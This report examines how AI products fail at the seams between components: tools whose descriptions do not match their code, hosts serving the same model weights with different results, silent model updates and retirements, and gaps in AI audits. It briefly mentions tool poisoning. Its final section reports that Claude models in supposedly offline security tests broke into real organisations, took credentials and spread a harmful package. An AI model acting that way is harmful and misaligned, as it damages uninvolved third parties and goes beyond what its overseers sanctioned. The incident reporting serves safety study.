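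*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) studies tools whose descriptions do not match their code. Often a programmer has forgotten to update the description after changing the code, or to mention a precondition, default setting or side effect. Suppose a tool is described as returning "the customer's orders", but by default it returns only those from the last 30 days. An agent asked about an order from two months ago would receive an empty list and report that no such order exists. The tool would pass its own tests, and the agent would have been right to choose it based on its description.

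Someone may also write a false description on purpose, to make a tool appear safer or more capable than it is. This overlaps with tool poisoning, an attack in which the description steers the model into harmful behaviour. But a poisoned description can match its tool's code exactly, so a check that compares descriptions with code would miss it. A filter for suspicious instructions would miss the 30-day limit.

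An agent with an accurate description of a tool can still receive a false report of what the tool did. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes cases in which a server reports success although the tool failed. The agent then continues as if the work were done, much as the heating controller acted on an average that included a missing reading. In another of the paper's cases, a tool ran successfully but its results never properly reached the agent, which gave incomplete answers.

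*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) classifies problems that developers reported, including 16 in which a server declared or registered a tool incorrectly, for example with wrong parameter definitions, and 7 in which the tool and the server used incompatible data formats. Only 3 concerned poor error reporting. Faults that somebody noticed are more likely to be reported, so silent ones, such as a tool reporting success when it failed, are probably undercounted. The reports also don't include the number of tools that worked, so nobody can calculate from them how often an MCP tool misleads its user.

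### Audits of AI systems and of aircraft

Testing the assembled system on suitable inputs would reveal most of these faults. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed research on audits that do this for AI. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added documents from their own collection. Of the resulting 4,259 documents, 58 treated system integration as central to an AI audit.

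That share is small, but not as small as it looks, because the total includes 1,443 duplicates and 25 retracted papers. Removing them leaves about 2,800 documents, and the broad search terms also brought in some that were not about auditing AI. The ratio therefore reflects how much the researchers had to sift, and does not show that only one or two AI audits in a hundred consider integration. The review also leaves out documents published since the search, technical standards, and companies' unpublished work.

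Of the 58 documents, 38 (65.5%) proposed or outlined an approach instead of applying an existing one. Together, the documents named 33 qualities to assess, most often technical performance. Only six assessed whether the connections between parts were compatible, although most of the faults in this section involved incompatible connections. Fewer than a third of the documents covered systems built on general-purpose or generative models.

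Davis and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where integration audits date from the 1960s and are mandatory for all aircraft. They identify three conditions that those audits meet:

- The auditors are independent and come from outside the organisation.
- They follow a systematic, traceable process that a standard or certification scheme lays down.
- They test for system-level faults at the level of the whole system.

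Most of the AI audits lacked an independent outside auditor. Over half the documents did not specify an auditor, and many assigned the work to a mix of developers, users and experts, some of whom would be judging their own product. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

Davis and colleagues' own examples suggest that the condition about system-level testing is harder to meet than they think. They consider it readily met because their review admitted only audits that looked beyond the model. But one document claims to audit systems that detect skin cancer and measures only the model's performance, such as its sensitivity. The Ariane project's flight simulations had a related weakness because they left out the real navigation units.

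Aerospace is also an imperfect comparison. The review opens with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. It attributes them partly to control software that was changed and put into service without adequate review, and partly to pilots who had not been trained to handle the resulting errors. The crashes happened even though aircraft were already subject to mandatory integration audits. Davis and colleagues describe such accidents as rare in the industry, but they give no figures showing how much of its safety record is due to the audits.

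Their most practical finding may be about access to information. An audit of a joined system needs information from everyone who supplied a part, yet only about a quarter of the documents discussed involving outside vendors. The audits of general-purpose AI systems assessed the risks of the supplier's model separately from those of the integrator's application, and suppliers and integrators rarely worked together to trace a problem from one to the other. Both the sentiment service and JournalBot's arithmetic could have passed such separate audits. Makers of medical devices have trade secrets too, but their industry's shared audit programme gives regulators full access to the systems they audit.

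## The same model weights served by different hosts

An AI product can also depend on a firm that neither trained the model nor wrote the application. When a supplier publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable hardware can become a host, which runs the model and sells access to it over the internet. For the last quarter of 2025, Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 29 hosts in the directory of AI Ping, a service that measures hosts and forwards requests to them, and 23 of those hosts offered DeepSeek-V3.1. A host is both an integrator, because it combines the weights with other software, and a supplier to the developers who buy from it. Those developers often choose a host by price and speed, assuming that the same weights give the same answers everywhere.

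### What a host adds to the weights

To turn a model's weights into a service, a host also needs:

- a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each token a number;
- a chat template, which joins the messages of a conversation into one long text, with markers that indicate who is speaking;
- a tool-call parser, which finds the places where the model has written the name of a tool and the inputs for it, and turns them into a request that an application can carry out;
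- a number format, since storing the weights with fewer digits (quantization) saves memory but rounds them;
- sampling settings, which control how the software picks each next token from the probabilities the model calculates. At a temperature of 0 it takes the likeliest token, and higher temperatures give more variety.

Suppose a chat template builds its text from three pieces: a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's message ("Book a table for two at eight"), and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The supplier trained the model on conversations in this form, so after the last marker the model writes a reply or a call to a booking tool. If a host's software leaves out that marker, the text looks like an unfinished user message, and the model may continue it with "near the station, please". The host then returns those fluent words as the reply, and no program crashes, but nobody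 has booked the table.

### gpt-oss and the harmony format

OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. It had trained them on a new message format called harmony, which defines how to write conversations, reasoning and tool calls. OpenAI warns in the format's specification that the models will not work correctly without harmony.

OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* explains where hosts were likely to make mistakes. Most developers send messages in an older, widely used format called Chat Completions, so the host has to translate them into harmony, and a poor translation makes the model worse at using tools. OpenAI also released the weights in MXFP4, a fairly new number format that existing software could not handle without changes.

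Tool calls create another difficulty because gpt-oss can make them in the middle of its reasoning. To continue, it needs its earlier reasoning along with the tool's result, so the host must return the reasoning to the application, and the application must send it back. But developers had not agreed on a name for this field in Chat Completions messages. Some software used "reasoning" and some used "reasoning_content", so an application that looked for one name could lose the reasoning from a host that used the other.

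Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, soon tested the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, at different hosts. It used the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, set the model's reasoning effort to "high", and ran the test 32 times per host. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduced these median scores:

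| Host | First results | 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

CompactifAI's maker sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score and makes it a poor example of a mismatch. Azure's 80% is a better example. Azure was using an old version of vLLM, a free program that many hosts use to run models. That version ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort even when the customer had asked for high. A typical run solved 24 problems instead of 28, a difference that customers would hardly have noticed unless they compared Azure with another host.

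*Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a similar fault at Amazon. Epoch AI reached Amazon's copy of gpt-oss through OpenRouter, an intermediary that forwards requests to many hosts. The effort setting did not arrive correctly, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

Willison called for a conformance suite, a set of tests that every correct implementation should pass. He noted that this is harder for language models than for ordinary software, because the same request can produce different answers even at a temperature of 0. OpenAI's published procedure deals with this by setting pass marks. A script sends the host requests that require tools, then checks that the model called the right tool and that the responses have the right structure. A host should have no invalid requests and score over 90% on two measures. These are usually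 defined as the share of tasks on which at least one of several attempts succeeds and the share on which every attempt succeeds. OpenAI calls this a smoke test, meaning a quick check for major faults. For more certainty, the host can run longer tests in mathematics, science and health and compare its scores with OpenAI's.

The quick check would probably have missed Azure's fault, since a model working at medium effort can still call the right tool. The mathematics test could have exposed the fault, because OpenAI's instructions for that test specify high effort and 16 attempts at each problem.

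*Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user's post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that the template published with gpt-oss-120b differed from the harmony format's written specification, mostly in how it handled tool calls. A host could therefore have used the supplied template unchanged and still have departed from the specification.

### Moonshot AI tests its hosts

Hospitals had to test Epic's sepsis model themselves, but Kimi K2's supplier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tested the integrators. Moonshot designed the model for agents, which depend on tools. After users complained about failed tool calls, it compared hosts and published the results in its *K2 Vendor Verifier*.

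The test sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. One measure is the share of tool calls that are valid, meaning that their inputs fit the definition of the tool. Another is whether the host's model calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's. If each of them calls a tool on 1,000 requests, and 800 of those requests are the same, the agreement score is 80%. (The score is an F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.) Because of randomness, Moonshot's service agreed with itself only about 84% of the time, so the company accepted anything above 80% for this version of the model. These are some of its results from 15 November 2025:

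| Host | Requests with a tool call | Valid | Agreement with Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | – |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | 80% or more |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.7% | 80% or more |
| Baseten | 1,243 | 72.5% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Five of the 12 outside companies in the full results produced no invalid tool calls, while at four others 27% to 28% of calls were invalid. Checking only validity would have missed the problem at Groq, where every call was valid but the model often used tools on different requests than it did at Moonshot. A newer model, Kimi K2 Thinking, called tools on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests when hosted by Chutes, compared with 1,958 when hosted by Moonshot.

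An engineer who ran this test on vLLM found several causes. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the first run produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. Most of the failures came from the same mistake as in the invented template above. Kimi's template added the marker that opens the assistant's turn only if the calling program requested it through a parameter, which the template accepted but did not declare. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only declared parameters, so it dropped this one without an error, and the text ended right after the user's message.

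Two smaller mismatches involved conversation history. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, but the template expected plain text and inserted the list into the prompt as code. Kimi also expected every past tool call to have an identifier such as "functions.search:0". If the history came from another system and contained "search:0", the model sometimes copied the shorter form, and vLLM's parser then discarded an otherwise valid tool call. Moonshot's own service avoided this by renaming old identifiers before passing them to the model.

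Moonshot changed its template, and the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Of the 1,325 calls in the final run, 24% were still invalid, often because the model had called tools that the request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with the Enforcer, a component that blocks any token that would lead to an unavailable tool. vLLM had no such component, so Moonshot's perfect score was partly due to software that did not come with the weights. The four hosts with 27% to 28% invalid calls scored close to vLLM and SGLang, another free program for running models, so they probably lacked an equivalent of the Enforcer too.

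### What changed after publication

The published test led directly to the repairs in Kimi's template, and the engineer also proposed changes to vLLM. Moonshot advised hosts to update their software, rename old identifiers and force tool calls into the right format. Groq's staff said in a reply to users, *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, that they were working on such enforcement. Until it was ready, Groq would return an error when it detected a failed tool call, so the application could retry.

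It is unclear how much hosts improved overall, because an earlier edition of the test used a different similarity score, described in SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, and its results can't be compared directly with November's. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it has a commercial interest in the ranking. It treats its own service's responses as correct, so a host that chose tools more sensibly than Moonshot would lose points. However, half of the requests are public, so hosts and customers can repeat much of the test.

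In 2026 Moonshot released a broader test of hosts along with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong sampling settings. The new test first checks that a host enforces the right settings, then covers images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers are meant to expose memory faults and rounding errors that short tests can miss. The full test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also began giving hosts early access to models so they could test them before release, and promised a public leaderboard.

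*The Benchmark Gap*, Fireworks AI's account of hosting Kimi K2.5, says that Moonshot wanted requests rejected if a customer changed certain sampling settings. Fireworks instead made Moonshot's values the default and let customers override them, because developers expected that freedom. Both policies are reasonable, but a developer who moves between hosts could be surprised by either.

Fireworks also found faults that resemble the heater's missing reading. Some applications sent the value "null" when an earlier message had no reasoning attached. The template could print this as a word, and after enough repetitions the model began writing it in its own replies. On launch day, an overloaded gateway returned empty responses with the code for success instead of "too many requests", so customers' programs did not try again.

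### Three faults at Anthropic

A company that both trains and hosts its model can make the same kinds of mistake. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three types of chip, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some answers worse in August and early September of that year:

- A routing error sent some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for very long ones. It began on 5 August with 0.8% of requests and reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load.
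- A wrong setting on Google's chips, called TPUs, occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.
- A change in how the software selected tokens on TPUs triggered a fault in Google's compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip.

The third fault began with a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude's software calculated the probability of each possible next token in a 16-bit format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. TPUs work naturally with 32-bit numbers, and the compiler was allowed to convert some steps to 32 bits to save time. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely. As a simplified example, suppose a 32-bit step calculates the highest probability as 0.4012 and sets that as the minimum for keeping a token. If the next step uses the same probability stored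 in 16 bits, about 0.4004, it falls below the minimum and the software discards the best token.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared at a temperature of 0, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers found the precision mismatch, rewrote the code to remove it, and took out the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. This exposed a second problem that the workaround had been hiding. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the software used an approximate method that should have risked errors only among the least likely ones. But for some configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), it returned completely wrong results.

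The compiler fault was hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and moved some more steps to 32-bit numbers, which slightly reduced efficiency.

Anthropic routinely ran benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and tried changes on small groups of users first. It says these missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one bad token may not make a benchmark answer wrong. The tests were also noisy. Even if every misrouted answer had been wrong, the initial misrouting rate of 0.8% would have lowered the score of a benchmark run through the same servers by at most 0.8 points on average. Chance alone can change a score by more than that. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss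 on a set of 198 science questions, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and it found similar variation when it changed nothing.

Users had noticed problems that the tests missed, but their complaints were confusing because the symptoms differed between platforms. Follow-up requests also tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company has since developed tests that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

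### Differences between hosts in 2026

OpenRouter's data indicate that the choice of host still affected tool calls in 2026. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026), published in March, reported that tool-call error rates fell after the company began moving poorly performing hosts to the back of the queue. The rate fell from roughly 8% to about 1% for GLM-5 and GLM-4.7, and from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b. The weights were the same before and after, so the choice of host probably accounts for much of the difference. But the figures cover only about two days, and OpenRouter was promoting its own product.

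Oliva found that rounding the weights had no measurable effect on tool calls by itself and blamed the parsers instead, though customers often suspect that hosts round too heavily to cut costs. The differences were largest just after a model's release, when the software for running it was still changing. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, had already reported that hosts' gpt-oss benchmark scores converged within about a month, but found that tool use varied far more between hosts than ordinary benchmarks suggested. Epoch AI likewise found that hosts served a new model noticeably worse than an established one. Some of the failures it counted were refused requests and answers cut off early, not bad reasoning.

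Li and colleagues found that hosts listed fairly similar prices for the same model but varied more in speed, how much text they accepted, which message formats they supported and how they handled errors. A host could claim to support a format but return a wrong error code or an empty error message. An application that worked with one host could therefore fail with another even if both gave equally good answers. Li and colleagues did not test the quality of answers.

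A customer without a trusted copy of the model has little to compare a host with. OpenRouter mainly compares hosts with one another. According to its current *Auto Exacto* documentation, a host loses its place if its benchmark score falls well below the median that hosts of the same model achieved in roughly the first three weeks of testing. This finds outliers, but if most hosts ran the same faulty version of vLLM, the median would reflect the fault. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead sends a host the same tightly restricted prompt many times, counts how often each answer comes back, and compares the pattern with a reference. The method does not need the host's probabilities. Its results agreed closely with a measure calculated from those probabilities where they were available, but that was on only three routes, which is a small test.

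### Are these just ordinary bugs?

Some of these cases are component faults. Anthropic's routing error and stray characters broke its own requirement that every platform give equivalent answers, and the approximate method failed at its stated purpose. A host that gave gpt-oss text outside the harmony format would have violated a published specification. Azure's old software ignored a setting the customer had explicitly chosen, and Fireworks's gateway reported success when it should have reported an overload.

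Other faults arose where no rule covered the behaviour. There was no agreed name for the field that holds a model's reasoning. The missing Kimi marker resulted from a template that worked as Moonshot intended and a security rule that vLLM's developers had chosen deliberately. The compiler's change of precision was also expected, under a setting that is on by default. The tool-call identifiers are a mixed case. Kimi's documentation specified their format, but only Moonshot's own service renamed the identifiers in old conversations to match it.

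None of these faults was in the weights, and engineers fixed them by changing ordinary code, templates and settings. This is evidence that the opacity of AI models did not cause the faults, though it did make some of them harder to notice. A conventional program can be written to reject a message with a missing marker, but a model will continue almost any text, and its answer may be only slightly worse. The engineer who tested Kimi on vLLM found the missing marker by building the full prompt separately and bypassing the usual template step. A host's customers often cannot do this because they never see the text the model receives.

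## A hosted model that changes after the product is built

Even with a good host, a model's behavior can change after the product is built, because suppliers keep replacing their models. An integrator writes a prompt for a hosted model, builds software around the answers, tests the product and releases it. Months later the supplier may serve a new version under the same name, or shut the old one down. The new version usually does better on benchmarks, but it can break a product that depended on a particular behavior of the old one.

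### Habits that nobody promised

This also happens in conventional code, as in Shaw's two examples from wafer-measuring software, the unpublished data and the bug fix. To see how a bug fix can do harm, suppose a gauge reports every layer as 2 nanometres too thick, and a client corrects for this by subtracting 2 from each reading. When the supplier repairs the gauge, the client's figures become 2 nanometres too low, even though the gauge now meets its specification and the client's program hasn't changed.

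A language model has many more behaviors of this kind. Its documentation describes how to send a request and where to find the reply, but includes little about the reply's wording. A refund program might ask the model for "yes" or "no" and act only on the exact word "yes", so it would ignore the answer if a new version replied "Yes". Longer answers may not fit on the screen, and shorter ones may sound brusque to a child using a tutoring program. A help desk that transfers a customer to a person whenever the reply contains "I'm sorry" depends on the model using that phrase in its refusals.

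### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, measured several such changes. They sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Test | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
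| Programs accepted after removing extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Numbers correctly identified as prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Average length of those answers | 638 characters | 4 characters |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Research questions answered correctly by a LangChain agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

For the programming test, the researchers took 50 recent problems from LeetCode, a website that runs programs and checks their results. They asked for code only and submitted the replies unedited. LeetCode accepted 26 of the March version's programs but only 5 of the June version's. The June version had put three quotation marks and the word "python" before the code, and three more marks after it. Chat windows use these marks to format code, but they are not valid Python. With the extra text removed, 35 of the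 June programs passed. The June version wrote more working programs, but most would have failed in an integrator's software that ran them unaltered.

The update that broke other products made the LangChain agent work better. LangChain is a toolkit for building applications on language models, and its agent needed replies in a fixed format. Before the update, the March version of GPT-4 often failed to follow that format. For one question it found the right answer, that two people were both Democrats, but the agent reported that it could not read the reply.

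Chance does not explain changes of this size. When the researchers ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey, its answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed.

### Behaviour and capability

Many readers of the study's first version, which covered only four tasks, concluded that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that its behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost capability. A capability is something a model can do with a suitable prompt, while its behaviour is what it does with a particular one. They explained that a model acquires its capabilities in months of expensive training that the supplier never repeats. The supplier then regularly adjusts the model's behaviour with much cheaper training.

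They also objected that the first edition had not checked whether the code was correct apart from its formatting. The later edition did, and its 70% figure supports their objection. The prime-number test is harder to interpret. The first edition had tested only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost everything prime, while the June version called almost everything composite, so both were essentially guessing.

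Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This is a weak rebuttal because their composites were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that called a number composite only if it was even or ended in 5 would score about 84% on their test. The March version's 84.0% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could ever identify primes. There is better evidence that the June version stopped following the instruction to reason step by step and replied with a single word.

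Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a change in behaviour can harm users as much as a loss of capability, and that deployed code might break. An integrator may be able to recover a capability that is still there by writing a new prompt, but only after discovering the problem. Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined, but thought the lack of release notes might matter more, because developers were building on a platform that changed without explanation.

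### Newly wrong answers

An update can also replace some right answers with wrong ones while raising the average score. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls this a negative flip. Suppose the old model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the new one gets 860. The new model might have corrected 100 old mistakes and made 40 new ones. If an integrator's customers mostly ask those 40 questions, the update makes the product worse for them.

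*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates within families of small, freely available models. The new models were between 4 and 20 percentage points more accurate on average, but all five updates caused negative flips, in which the new model gets a question wrong that the old one got right. In one question, Judy teaches 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying 15 dollars each. The older model, Qwen2.5, correctly calculated her weekly income as 7,425 dollars. Qwen3 gave 2,925 dollars, the income from 13 classes instead of 33.

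Researchers have developed several ways to reduce such errors. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) blends the old and new weights, for example by taking 30% of each old value and 70% of the new one. It reports fewer negative flips with no loss of the new model's accuracy. *MUSCLE* (2024) trains a small add-on to make the new model more compatible with the old one. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips by about 40%. The same study found that flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better. *FlipGuard* (2024) describes an earlier method in which the old model chooses among answers proposed by the new one.

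A supplier could use any of these methods before releasing an update, but a customer who sees only the answers cannot blend weights or train the add-on. Sheng and Lu tried a method closer to what an integrator might do. They used the old model for the 10% of requests most likely to have flipped. This restores some right answers but loses others that only the new model gets right. Of the three cases they discuss, only one showed a clear net gain. It was 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems on a test of 164. The method also needs internal data that hosted models often do not provide, and it works only while the old model is available.

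### From one supplier to everyone downstream

A changed model can affect people who have never dealt with its supplier. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, draw the AI industry as a graph, with an arrow from each model or dataset to whatever somebody builds from it. In one of their examples, a company adapts another company's language model to build an app that summarises doctors' visits. A clinic that buys the app may not know which model it uses. If the summaries change, the clinic has no reason to suspect a model update two steps away. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) similarly describes suppliers as affecting everyone downstream, including end users.

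Hopkins and colleagues say that control is dispersed when a supplier can make a change that the integrator cannot reverse by altering its own part. An integrator could remove GPT-4's formatting marks with a line of code. But if a sentiment service began returning only "positive" or "negative" instead of a score, no later code could recover the score. Hopkins and colleagues offer this as a definition and do not test it on version updates. Their experiments do include models that the supplier had trained to meet a standard of fairness. Builders who adapted these models could undo that choice, but doing so set back their other aims.

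### Fixed versions and forced retirement

Suppliers partly protect integrators by offering dated versions, or snapshots. An integrator who requests a model by its dated name has pinned the version, and a newer release will not replace it. Both GPT-4 versions in the 2023 study were snapshots, so a product pinned to the March version would not have changed in June. Undated names are riskier. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same undated name. Within two months, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

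Pinning works only until the supplier shuts the snapshot down. With an ordinary software library, an integrator can keep an old copy and continue using it, but a retired hosted model rejects every request. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, summarises the three main suppliers' policies and estimates how often developers moved to another model only after the shutdown:

| Supplier | Notice promised | Moved after shutdown |
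|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | 89% |
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones, as little as two weeks for previews | 66% |
| Google | An earliest possible shutdown date for generally available Gemini models, at least two weeks for previews | 64% |

Kim searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced a retired model, and compared their dates with the suppliers' announcements. Across all three suppliers, an estimated 82% of the changes were made after the model was shut down. In a hand-checked sample of these late changes, 40% were repairs to a working product, 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure, and 14% only tidied up lists of models. The search also missed applications that their developers had abandoned, so the 82% should not be read as the share of applications that broke.

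In 14 of 180 confirmed cases, the failure was hard to notice because the application hid the error, for example by returning an empty result or an apologetic message. One program for identifying dogs answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The program was no longer receiving answers from any model, so a more careful test of the old model could not have prevented this failure.

Switching to a replacement model may take more than changing the model's name in the code. Some newer models reject settings that the old ones accepted. Applications that only sent prompts typically needed 6 new lines of code, but those built on a specially trained copy of the retired model needed nearly 700, because the training does not carry over. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, but this does not by itself keep the models available to customers.

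### Tests that belong to the integrator

An integrator can prepare for a replacement by keeping a regression test and running it on the new version before switching. The test is a fixed set of requests with a rule for judging each answer. If the requests come from the product's own users and pass through its own code, the test would immediately catch a fault like GPT-4's formatting marks. It would also show whether the new model's mistakes matter to this product. Few developers appear to do this. Only 4.5% of the code changes in Kim's study mentioned an evaluation or regression test, although 11% added at least one line that checked a result.

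Tests can still miss rare errors. If an update newly breaks 1% of requests, a test of 100 random requests has about a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰). Because answers also vary from run to run, Kaplan recommends comparing the old model with itself before comparing it with the new one.

Changing a model's settings can also change its behaviour. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that was partly harmful, then tested it with questions about self-interest. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers showed little sign of harm until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An integrator who tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could therefore release behaviour that the test never measured. Kaplan caused the change deliberately in a small model,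 so the experiment does not show how often a supplier's update would do this.

A test also requires access to both versions, or at least a record of the old version's answers. When a supplier changes the model behind an undated name, the integrator's customers may receive the new version before the integrator can test it.

### How much notice helps

A longer notice period gives integrators time to test and rewrite. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building agents, and only 13% of the related changes in Kim's study came after the shutdown. For three Anthropic models with 60 to 76 days' notice, the share was between 86% and 98%.

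The evidence that longer notice generally reduces late changes is weaker than this contrast suggests. OpenAI gave six months' notice for an early version of GPT-4 that could read images, and 97% of developers' changes still came late. Across 13 retirements, the link between longer notice and fewer late changes could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Kim finds a much stronger link by counting thousands of individual changes, but changes away from the same model all had the same notice period, so they are not independent evidence. Developers may also have planned further ahead for the Assistants API because they had to rewrite their code instead of changing a model name.

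Customers don't always get notice before they lose access. Davis and colleagues mention Belo, an Argentine financial company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. Software that can switch between suppliers might have helped if someone had already tested the product with the alternative. In Kim's study, only 3% of changes were in applications that already had such a switching layer, and 70% of those changes were still late.

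### Hosting and opacity

Suppliers can also break ordinary software remotely. Shaw describes a faulty configuration file that the security company CrowdStrike sent to customers in July 2024, causing outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. Forced retirement likewise results from hosting, since a company that runs published weights on its own machines can keep an old model for as long as it can maintain the equipment.

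A model's opacity makes it harder to predict what an update will change. A supplier can list the functions it has altered in a conventional program, but it cannot list the answers that will differ after it retrains a model. Access to the weights would only partly solve this. Sheng and Lu could inspect the internal workings of both the old and new versions, but found no single measure that reliably identified which answers had become wrong across tasks and updates.

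## The 2026 security tests that were wrongly believed to be offline

AI laboratories also build systems from other companies' parts when they test their own models. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests that Anthropic had believed were cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were working in a test range (a set of connected machines) built by its evaluation partner Irregular, and that the range had an open internet connection. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, in three incidents, that reached real organisations.

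Irregular tests AI models for security risks before their release. In a funding announcement, Irregular (2025) named OpenAI and Anthropic among the laboratories it worked with. In this case, Irregular supplied the range as a component, and Anthropic, the integrator, connected it to its own model, prompt and control software.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. In each one, a model received a fictional scenario and instructions to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, called the flag. Anthropic ran the models without the filters that block hacking in its released products, to measure what the models could do.

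On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and brought the total to seven runs. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four.

| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | How its reasoning described the real systems | How the attack ended |
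|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target and could not abort the task | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with the target's name | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding (in the run that Anthropic studied most closely) |
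| Mythos 5 | It planned to publish a harmful software package for the fictional company to install | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The range shut down its target | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped by itself |

The Opus 4.7 runs took credentials from the real company and reached several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5's package was public for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. The model used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything when it first contacted them.

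### What the laboratory, the vendor and the models believed

Anthropic believed that the range was offline, and its prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the open connection until late July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the access as unintentional, and it reports a second mistaken belief, that the name of a fictional target did not belong to anyone.

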